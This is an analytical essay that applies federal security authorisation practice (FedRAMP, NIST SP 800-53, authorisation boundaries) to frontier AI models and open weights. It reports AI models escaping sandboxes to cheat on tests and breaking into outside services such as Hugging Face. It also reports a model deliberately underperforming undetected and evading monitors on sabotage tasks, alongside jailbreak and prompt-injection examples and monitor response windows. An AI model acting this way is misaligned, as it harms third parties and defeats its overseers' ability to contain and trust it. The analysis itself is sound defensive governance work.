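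In 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers stole emails from senior US officials through GCC, a cheaper counterpart to GCC High that FedRAMP had already authorised. The breach shows that authorisation does not guarantee security, but individual breaches are not enough to judge how well it works overall, because nobody knows how many the reviews have prevented.

The defence of the process therefore depends on what it makes organisations do, such as keeping an inventory of their systems. GAO could report that 44% of the State Department's systems had authorisations because there was a count of the systems and a rule to check them against. The inventory was imperfect, since the department's central database did not draw on all available sources, but most of the other problems would have been harder to find without one. Reviews can also uncover faults directly. According to meeting minutes that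 ProPublica obtained, a FedRAMP reviewer said the team had found an issue each time it managed to see inside one of the "black boxes".

Another benefit is that somebody is responsible. The Pentagon's auditors could identify the five officials, establish why they had not read the documents, and recommend that they reconsider. But responsibility can give an official a reason to defend an earlier decision. The Justice Department official who had approved GCC High later pressed FedRAMP to authorise it. If FedRAMP had refused and there had been a serious hack, she would have been held responsible. She stands by the department's evaluation.

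The third argument concerns independence. The Pentagon deliberately separates authority over security from authority over purchasing, so that pressure to deliver on time and within budget does not override security. This separation also leaves its authorising officials with little reason to hurry. An organisation that copies the arrangement would need some other way to give the person who signs a reason to avoid delay.

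Carroll severely criticises the process but wants to keep review before use. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, had proposed dropping the advance requirements and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this because a financial penalty cannot undo the exposure of sensitive data. The same objection applies to open weights, which a developer cannot recall.

### What the reforms have achieved so far

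The oldest of the current reforms is the continuous ATO, which Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, established in 2018. The official authorises the process a team uses to build and test its software, and the team can then release updates without a new authorisation for each one. The Pentagon set department-wide criteria in 2024. The continuous ATO has made updates much faster for teams that qualify, but it does little for newcomers, because a system still needs a complete initial review first, as the NIST passages in Rise8's *Policy* show.

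Most claims about very fast approvals, such as "ATO in a day", likewise come from teams that already know their authorising official and have automated much of the paperwork. An application built for a government-approved platform can inherit more than 80% of its required controls. A company with an unfamiliar product has none of these advantages. Carroll concludes from practitioners' accounts that the early steps, which reforms have mostly not changed, take up a disproportionate share of such a company's time. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but she finds that agencies rarely achieve it.

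FedRAMP 20x attempts to automate the authorisation of cloud services, using machine-readable documents, automatic checks of evidence and AI-assisted assessments. It covers only unclassified services. FedRAMP has reported record numbers of new authorisations, while its staff has shrunk to about two dozen and its annual budget to $10 million, the lowest in a decade. People who have worked there told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp, but the General Services Administration says that oversight has become stronger. The number of authorisations doesn't show who is right, because careless and efficient reviewers would both approve more services.

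In September 2025, the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace static checklists with automation and continuous monitoring. Its ten principles also include reciprocity and a focus on critical controls. When Carroll published her study in August 2026, it was too early to judge the results. She expected the construct to help most with cloud applications that fit existing platforms, and thought it unclear whether new kinds of AI system would benefit.

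Congress has gone further in changing what officials are accountable for. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set deadlines for authorisations, offer appeals when they stall, and explain delays in writing. The Pentagon must also report regularly to Congress on its decisions, denials and the qualifications of its workforce. These reports may supply some of the figures that Carroll could not find. As she describes them, though, they do not have to cover breaches of authorised systems, so Congress could learn that approvals are faster but not whether the approved systems are secure.

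## How would controls be selected for a frontier model?

The claims agency took its starting set of controls from a published baseline. NIST has not published one for frontier models, and its impact ratings leave out the harm that authorised users could do with these models. Most leading developers instead rate what the model can do. They set capability thresholds, test the model against them, and add safeguards for each threshold it crosses.

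### Thresholds and the safeguards attached to them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a category only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary fraud falls well below that threshold, and OpenAI deals with such harms outside the framework.

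Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk.

| Category | High | Safeguards required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human help |
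| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
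| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

Misalignment here means that the model itself does something nobody authorised, with no malicious user involved.

The claims agency could set its impact level before any code was written because it knew what information the system would hold. A frontier developer has to train a model before testing it, and the results can be surprising. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. Safeguards that should shape a system's design may therefore have to be added to an existing model.

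OpenAI also rates each category separately, whereas the high-water mark gives a federal system one level based on its highest rating. A model that is strong at hacking and weak at biology needs only the cybersecurity safeguards. This saves effort, but if OpenAI rates one category too low, a high rating in another will not trigger the missing safeguards. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

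METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, eleven commit to protecting the model's weights, and all twelve describe safeguards on deployment. But only seven commit to testing that draws out a model's full ability. Magic and xAI set thresholds but do not commit to this kind of testing to check whether a model has reached them.

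Companies also set different thresholds. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Microsoft sorts models into levels by qualitative judgement, and xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores. Two companies could therefore test the same model and reach different ratings without either making a mistake. Federal agencies also use judgement when they decide whether a harm is "serious", but they apply the same definition and draw on the same baselines.

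### What happened when a model reached Critical

The Preparedness Framework lists no safeguards for the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The claims agency would have been in a similar position if its system had been rated high-impact and the high baseline had contained no controls.

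Astra was the first model to reach this level. After the August 7 assessment, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists these requirements as isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The model went on general release two days later.

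Smaller-scale work had continued throughout August, so development never stopped completely. OpenAI can reply that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical. By the time it did, it believed it had the safeguards. The requirement to halt therefore had little effect of its own, although the prospect of a Critical rating did slow the work.

*Path to Astra* gives two aims for safeguards at this level. They must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with the model's help, and they must rapidly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. These aims are reasonable, but they do not specify how robust or rapid the safeguards must be, so a developer with a different model could not use them as a checklist.

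OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so version 2, from April 2025, is still current. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was also still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks every frontier training run should have. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons, so a single company can use more than one list of risks to rate.

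### Protecting the model and protecting everyone else

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes between "effect on model" and "effect on world". The first covers attacks on the model itself, such as stealing its weights, tampering with its training data or knocking the service offline. The second covers the use of a normally working model to attack somebody else, as when a criminal opens an ordinary account and asks for help breaking into a hospital.

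SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, mostly deals with the first kind. A model's weights are a very large file, and agencies have long experience encrypting files, limiting who can open them and detecting attempts to copy them. Protecting training data from tampering and keeping a service for customers online are also familiar problems.

Securing the weights also protects outsiders, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. This is presumably why OpenAI requires security controls at the High threshold in all three categories. But even perfect security would not stop a paying customer from misusing the model, and the weights cannot be kept confidential once the developer publishes them.

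Some risks and controls fall on both sides of the distinction. A jailbreak is an attack on the model's safeguards, but most of the damage happens elsewhere. Logs help a developer find both thieves and abusive customers. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither case, since no outsider attacked the model and no customer misused it.

### What NIST has published so far

An overlay adjusts controls for a whole class of systems, and NIST has been preparing a series of them for AI since 2025. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project, which is now called NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS. An executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they previously wrote "Artificial Intelligence". The subject of the project remains the same, and it has five proposed use cases:

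- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent, which takes actions with limited human supervision
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The first four are mainly for organisations that use AI, so a frontier developer would use the fifth. The stated aim of all five is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, so they fall largely on the "effect on model" side.

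NIST has made little progress on the overlays. As of October 20, it listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue public drafts of an overview and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. Neither draft was on the project's page in October. The volume for developers is the fourth of five planned, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

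The outline gives a good idea of what an overlay will look like. It covers two ordinary business tasks, predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. NIST assumes the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate-impact and already put the moderate baseline in place. It then matches known attacks on AI systems to controls in the catalogue and adapts those controls to the task. Each entry gives the control's number, whether it is already in the moderate baseline, the stage of the model's life it applies to, and any changes or advice.

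For the least privilege control, NIST advises giving users, services, models and data pipelines only the access they need. Another of the eleven sample controls covers preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. In these samples, NIST leaves the control requirements unchanged and mostly adds explanation. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page written before the renaming, reflects the same view and describes managing risks to AI with methods similar to those for any software.

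Assuming moderate impact is sensible for a tool that screens job applications, but a frontier developer would probably have to start higher, because the theft of a model with dangerous abilities could cause catastrophic harm. NIST may revise this assumption, and it has asked reviewers whether it should add controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

NIST has separate guidance on harm to outsiders. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) for developers. The developers' overlay is supposed to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in AI 800-1 and in an existing NIST guide on secure development of AI models. This would connect the established catalogue of controls to misuse of a model by its own customers, which is the connection a release decision most needs. However, NIST has made the mapping conditional on resources, and it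 still called AI 800-1 a draft in October 2026.

### The call for a catalogue

SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families. In 2023, Ee and his colleagues knew of no equivalent for AI, so they recommended that NIST or an industry body write one for frontier models. They also described three ways to organise the work.

The functional approach starts from activities that any developer must carry out, such as governance or protection against dishonest insiders, and links them to the results they should achieve. Because it does not depend on a list of attacks, it gives some protection against threats nobody has thought of. Its weakness is that it produces a long list of worthwhile activities without showing which ones to do first.

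The lifecycle approach assigns safeguards to each phase of development and use so that developers deal with problems early, but it can miss activities that belong to no phase. OpenAI now selects some of its controls this way. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls once people are using the model.

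The threat-based approach is to collect the methods that attackers use and match defences to them. MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, already did part of this, and Ee and colleagues wanted to add methods of using AI to attack others. They also warned that such a database could help attackers, and suggested limiting access to it. The approach applies only to malicious people, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. A catalogue of known methods is also limited when the threats are new.

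Ee and colleagues recommended using all three approaches but starting with the functional one, because the NIST AI RMF already supplied much of the detail. To illustrate, they applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found room for stronger commitments on risk management culture, on pre-deployment reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and on monitoring and incident response after deployment.

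Developers have since written down much more, and METR (2025) has published a template for a safety and security framework, with sample language for a hypothetical developer and blanks to fill in. The template draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer therefore has to describe the next tier before its model reaches it.

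A template like this helps a company decide what its policy should cover. A catalogue like SP 800-53 is more detailed and lists safeguards that an assessor can test one at a time. The Preparedness Framework has an appendix of safeguards, security controls and ways to assess them, which is closer to what Ee and colleagues wanted. But OpenAI wrote it for its own models and describes the contents as illustrative.

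### Choosing controls for a model that can hack

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. The company plans to sell access through an online service without releasing the weights. The company and its ratings are invented.

Under the federal method, the company first rates its information. It rates the private source code that customers will upload as moderate for confidentiality, and the model's weights as high, because a thief would get the model's hacking ability without any safeguards. The whole service takes the highest of these ratings, known as the high-water mark, so the company starts from the 370 entries of the high baseline. The model's hacking ability affects the choice of controls only by making theft of the weights more dangerous.

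Many of the catalogue's families apply with little change.

| SP 800-53 family | Use for this service | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Let only the staff and programs that need the weights reach them | Share of accounts with access they do not need |
| Identification and authentication | Confirm the identity of staff and of customers with special access | Share of false identities that get through in a trial |
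| System and communications protection | Encrypt the weights, isolate test machines, block large transfers out | Amount of data that hired testers can remove before someone notices |
| Audit and accountability | Keep records of requests and of the model's actions | Share of test incidents that staff can reconstruct from the records |
| System and information integrity | Detect intruders and altered weights | Time from a planted change to an alert |
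| Supply chain risk management | Check where data and software components came from | Share of components with a verified origin |
| Incident response | Suspend accounts and warn possible victims | Time each step takes in a drill |

No existing control fits the company's other needs. The closest control for blocking dangerous answers is output filtering, which checks that a program's output is what the program should produce. But a working attack is sometimes the right output for this model, because a security team needs it to test its own network. The control cannot distinguish that team from a criminal who asks for the same code. The company could add its own controls to its security plan, but it would have to write the wording and the tests.

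| Need | Possible control | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get no serious help | Train the model to refuse; screen requests and answers with classifiers | Share of disguised harmful requests that get through |
| Defenders can still work | Give verified security teams wider access | Share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block |
| The model stays within its task | Alignment training; a monitor that can stop the model | Attempts to reach forbidden targets in tests |
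| The monitor catches concealed actions | Check the model's reasoning as well as its actions | Share of forbidden actions detected when testers tell the model to hide them |

Each of these measurements is easy to misread. Take refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the invented model did as well as Astra, and an attacker made ten attempts with the same independent chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success would be:

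1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

With the older model's refusal rate, it would be over 99%. The improvement is real, but a refusal rate above 90% sounds more reassuring than it should. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance of getting a harmful answer, and the company can suspend the account after the third try, which lowers it. One harmful answer also does not amount to a successful attack. The company should therefore measure both the share of single requests the model refuses and how much work a skilled team needs to complete a whole attack.

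Adding layers of control should help, but how much depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose 8.5% of harmful requests get past the model's own refusals, and a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests in general. If the two fail independently, only 0.85% get past both. But a cleverly disguised request may get past both for the same reason, and in the worst case the figure would stay at 8.5%. The company can't tell which case applies by testing the layers separately, so it has to test the complete service by attacking it.

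A stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate requests from defenders. If a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will stop about 10,000 of them. Even if it catches every harmful request, about 99% of the requests it flags will be harmless. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cybersecurity functions first.

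To test whether a model stays within its task, OpenAI used honeypots, decoy targets that the model has no permission to attack. In a simulation of the test behind the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of trials when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Even with no attempts in *n* independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If the invented company ran 300 trials without an attempt, it could rule out rates above roughly 1%, which would still allow thousands of attempts among a million similar tasks. The calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

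Monitoring is the second line of defence, and the company could adopt the targets OpenAI uses for its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The model could therefore keep running for up to an hour, and the company would have to determine how much damage it could do in that time. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

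A fast monitor is useful only if it detects the action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer restrictions than its predecessor. The invented company therefore needs two detection rates, one for a model that makes no effort to hide and one for a model that does, and should repeat both tests whenever it trains a new version.

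## Where does a general-purpose model begin and end?

An authorising official accepts the risk of one system, so someone must first decide what belongs to it. NIST defines the authorisation boundary as the scope of protection for an information system, meaning what an organisation agrees to protect under its direct management or within its responsibilities. The boundary also determines what the official is accountable for.

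At the benefits agency, the boundary includes the claims software, the database, the caseworkers and their procedures. The data centre is outside because it supplies guards and locks to many systems and has its own authorisation. The bank that receives the payment instructions is also outside. The agency must consider the risk of exchanging information with the bank, but the bank is responsible for its own computers.

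NIST gives agencies a lot of freedom in setting a system's boundary. The parts of a system are generally under the same direct management, meaning that someone has authority over their budget, programme or daily operation. They may also support the same mission, hold similar information or run in similar environments. A boundary that is too wide makes the risk needlessly complicated to manage, while one that is too narrow leaves the agency with more systems to manage separately, which may cost more.

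The hypothetical company that sells access to a model with hacking ability could draw a boundary in the same way. The boundary would include the weights, the computers that run them, the classifiers, the customer records and the staff, all of which the company manages directly. This boundary is sensible for protecting the model from theft, but much less useful for deciding whether to release it.

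### Harm to people outside the boundary

Under the NIST RMF, the authorising official accepts risks to outsiders, including individuals, other organisations and the nation. But when the claims system harms a claimant, the cause is usually something that happened to information inside the boundary, such as a leak or an altered payment, and controls inside the boundary can deal with it.

Suppose a customer uses the company's model to break into a hospital's network. Everything inside the company's boundary may be intact. The hospital's network has its own boundary and its own managers, who never agreed to the exposure and may not know the model exists. The company can reduce the danger with classifiers and refusals, but an assessor who tested only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of what the company manages might report no deficiencies before the attack.

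NIST has dealt with a similar gap before, in privacy. In 2016 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets information policy for federal agencies, required them to use the RMF for privacy risks that go beyond confidentiality. These include collecting too much information about people, relying on inaccurate records, and giving people no say in what happens to their data. Encryption cannot prevent an authorised but embarrassing disclosure, for instance, so NIST suggests other controls, such as explaining the agency's disclosure practices and letting people make choices about them, or processing the data so that it no longer identifies an individual. Agencies' separate privacy programmes select and assess these controls.

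A developer could set up a misuse programme on the same pattern, with its own controls and senior reviewer. NIST allows privacy programmes to consider how a system affects people's behaviour and autonomy when those effects matter more than the handling of their data. Some of the worries about AI models are quite similar.

The privacy precedent has limits, though. The benefits agency knows whose records it holds, so it can estimate the harm and notify the people affected, whereas the model company has no list of the hospitals that its customers might attack. The privacy precedent shows that the framework can cover harm from authorised activity once somebody with authority requires it, but a developer would need a different way of working out who is at risk.

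### One model for many missions

An authorisation to operate covers a system with a particular mission, so the deputy director at the benefits agency could judge that a slow recovery from backups was acceptable. With a general-purpose model, the same weights might draft letters for a charity, look for flaws in a bank's code and help an electricity company plan repairs. A wrong answer would embarrass the charity but could cut off the electricity company's customers. The impact of an error depends on how the model is used, which the developer often does not know.

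A NIST method for complicated systems may help. An agency can divide a system into subsystems, rate each one and give it suitable controls, although the whole system keeps the highest rating of any subsystem. A developer could treat cybersecurity work as one subsystem and letter-writing as another, and apply strict controls only to the first.

Keeping a model's subsystems apart is difficult. In an ordinary network, engineers can put two subsystems on separate machines and monitor the connection between them. All uses of a model run through the same weights, so the separation depends largely on whether a classifier recognises the kind of request. A customer who disguises an attack as a programming exercise has crossed from one subsystem to the other. NIST warns of a comparable mistake in office networks, where an agency rates each segment separately and then chooses controls that are too weak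 for the whole network.

Anthropic distinguishes its models by configuration, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the latest pair as one underlying model with different safeguards, and the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for the preceding release calls that pair "two configurations" of one model. Assessing each configuration separately is closer to federal practice than making a single decision about the weights, because each configuration has its own users and controls.

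Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a third route to the same model. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a product called Claude Security without joining the verification programme for security professionals. The product scans code for flaws, watches for changes and tracks repairs. Anthropic limits the task instead of vetting the customer's security team, so the product has something like a mission. An assessor could list its normal inputs and outputs and then try to misuse it. A general chat service is harder to narrow this way because customers pay for its breadth.

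### What customers add to a model

The NIST RMF allows for changes to systems. A significant change is one likely to affect a system's security or privacy, such as a new application, a new type of information, a modified control or an additional core mission. Each agency sets its own criteria for which changes are significant. A significant change can trigger a new authorisation, in which the agency retests only the affected controls, but routine monitoring can handle most changes. This process works because the system owner either makes the change or hears about it.

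Customers make many of the important changes to a hosted model themselves. They give it data to read and tools to operate, such as an email account or a payment system. Some also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples.

On Monday, a hypothetical travel agency connects a model to its brochures so that it can answer questions about hotels. On Wednesday, the agency adds its booking records, including passport numbers. On Friday, it lets the model send emails and issue refunds. The model's weights have not changed, but a mistake can now cost the agency money, and a dishonest traveller could hide instructions in an email in the hope that the model will follow them. Under NIST's criteria, the agency has probably made two significant changes. The model's developer may have seen only an increase in the agency's requests.

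Developers cannot test every combination of tools in advance. If a developer offers 20 optional tools, customers can combine them in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. Most of those combinations are no more dangerous than the individual tools. A developer could test all 190 possible pairs, but some problems arise only when three tools are combined, such as when a model can read private files, read messages from strangers and send information out. Customers also build tools that the developer has never seen.

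OpenAI has adopted something like the significant-change rule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* notes that the company must revise its safety reports under European rules if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI also lists monitoring after release and lessons from other deployed models as sources for its risk assessments. These measures should catch a change that OpenAI makes itself or a pattern across many customers, but they are unlikely to catch one travel agency's refund tool.

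A developer also changes every customer's system at once when it replaces a model with a new version. The travel agency's tests from last month were done on a model it no longer uses. NIST asks the owner of an application and the owner of the computers it runs on to coordinate on changes by either side, which is manageable for two offices in one agency. A developer with millions of customers can announce a new version, but it can't discuss the effects with each of them.

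Anthropic is trying to extend its monitoring into its customers' systems. Some businesses do not want it to keep their traffic for the usual 30 days. Help Net Security describes a feature called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs the automated monitoring on prompts and responses that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. In November 2026 it was in private beta with customers including Salesforce and Stripe, and eligible customers could continue without any retention until they adopted it. This puts Anthropic's safety control inside another company's boundary. NIST anticipates that the division between what a provider owns and what its customer owns "may be blurred", and lists this among the things that make a provider harder to trust. In this case Anthropic could also have reason to distrust its customer, since it would depend on the customer to keep the records intact.

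### Models that act on other people's systems

So far, a person outside the developer has caused the trouble, but an AI agent can also cross a boundary without anyone asking it to. Fortune (2026) reported that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI models had escaped from a controlled test environment to cheat on an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the other was unreleased. In August, Fortune added that the models had also hacked four other services, which it did not name.

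The models were running without their usual safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had expected them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for tests. Switching safeguards off makes sense when measuring hacking ability, because testers learn little from a model that refuses every task. But with the safeguards off, the sandbox was almost the only protection, and it failed to contain the models.

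After July, OpenAI reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. On September 20, another model in training got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot for help with its task. The company explains in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to gain access.

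Staff received an alert, but the automatic shutdown did not trigger. They stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, well past the 30 minutes that OpenAI had allowed in August for ruling out a false alarm. The breach was much less serious than the one in July, but it showed that the assumption about internet access was wrong and that detecting a breach did not guarantee the run would be stopped quickly.

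OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The interruption began on September 20, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* gives October 1 as the restart date. Frontier training now runs offline, and the models use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also had its own AI agents attack the services it had kept connected. In almost every one, the agents found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that later in October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

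A security engineer might see nothing new here. Sandboxes can fail, insiders can abuse their access, and SP 800-53 has controls for both. OpenAI's repairs were mostly familiar, including tighter isolation and fewer permissions. OpenAI also followed the old principle of layered defence when it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

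But the system that OpenAI was trying to contain found the gaps itself. In an ordinary authorisation, the owner lists the connections to other systems and assesses the risk of each one. Hugging Face had not agreed to a connection with OpenAI's test environment, and OpenAI had not planned one, so neither could have assessed it. A boundary on a diagram is therefore weak evidence that a system is contained if that system can look for ways out. The developer needs to have somebody attack the boundary, and to repeat the test with each more capable model.

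The owners of the other systems also need to hear about a breach. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, UA.News reports. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports making such notices compulsory. A developer would have to write promptly to any organisation whose security controls its model had circumvented during development or testing, if the model also materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The victim would get a chance to repair the damage but no say beforehand, and the developer would presumably be the first to judge what was material.

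Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about such tests had made the company less certain.

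Anthropic also measures how readily its models escape a sandbox. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
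| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% in about five months is large, and it happened while the models were becoming more capable. Even so, 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is about 56. The figure mainly measures what the model does when obeying the limits means failing. It does not estimate how often the model would break out in ordinary work, where it can usually finish a task without breaking any rules. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the true rate is higher than the measured one.

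Longer tasks make prediction harder still, because a persistent model has more opportunities to take an unwanted action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work produced new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests, so the staff who first used the model were in effect part of the assessment.

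### When the weights are public

A developer that hosts a model manages the system it runs in, including the account checks, classifiers and monitors. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can run copies in their own systems without the developer's safeguards, and only the properties of the weights themselves carry over.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but the effect can be weak to begin with, and anyone with a copy can try to train it away. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in an evaluation that NIST published. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. It was less capable than the leading models, though. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on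 average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The British institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, The Decoder reports, but it warned that their growing abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less capable of cyberattacks by removing cyberattack material from its training text and practice tasks while keeping general programming. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot did this during training because people can alter or remove filters once they have downloaded a model.

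The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, 2026. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of the measured ability (81.0 ÷ 90.5 ≈ 0.90) and still outperformed its predecessor. One likely explanation for the remaining ability is that a model that can write software well can also infer a good deal about how to break it.

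Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to other models, so it rises whenever another developer releases a stronger one. The reasoning is that criminals gain little from a model if they can already get better help elsewhere. However, that better help usually comes from hosted models, whose developers can screen requests and suspend accounts. An attacker may find a somewhat weaker model more useful if it has no such obstacles.

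Nobody can guarantee that the missing knowledge will stay missing. A group with enough computing power could collect material on hacking and train its copy of K3.1 Pro on it. Before publishing a model, a developer could test for this by fine-tuning a copy on publicly available material and measuring how much of the lost ability returns and how much work that takes. If most of it returned after a day's work, the model's score before fine-tuning would be a poor guide to the risk of release.

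There is also a case for publishing. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small water company could run such a model on its own machines without sending its code to anyone. Lehane makes a similar point for OpenAI, adding that most open models are not at the frontier and compete on cost, control and speed. He also says that safety rules for frontier models should not become indirect restrictions on open weights. This is persuasive for models well behind the frontier. But removing hacking material weakens the water company's defences as well as the criminal's attack, because both use the same knowledge.

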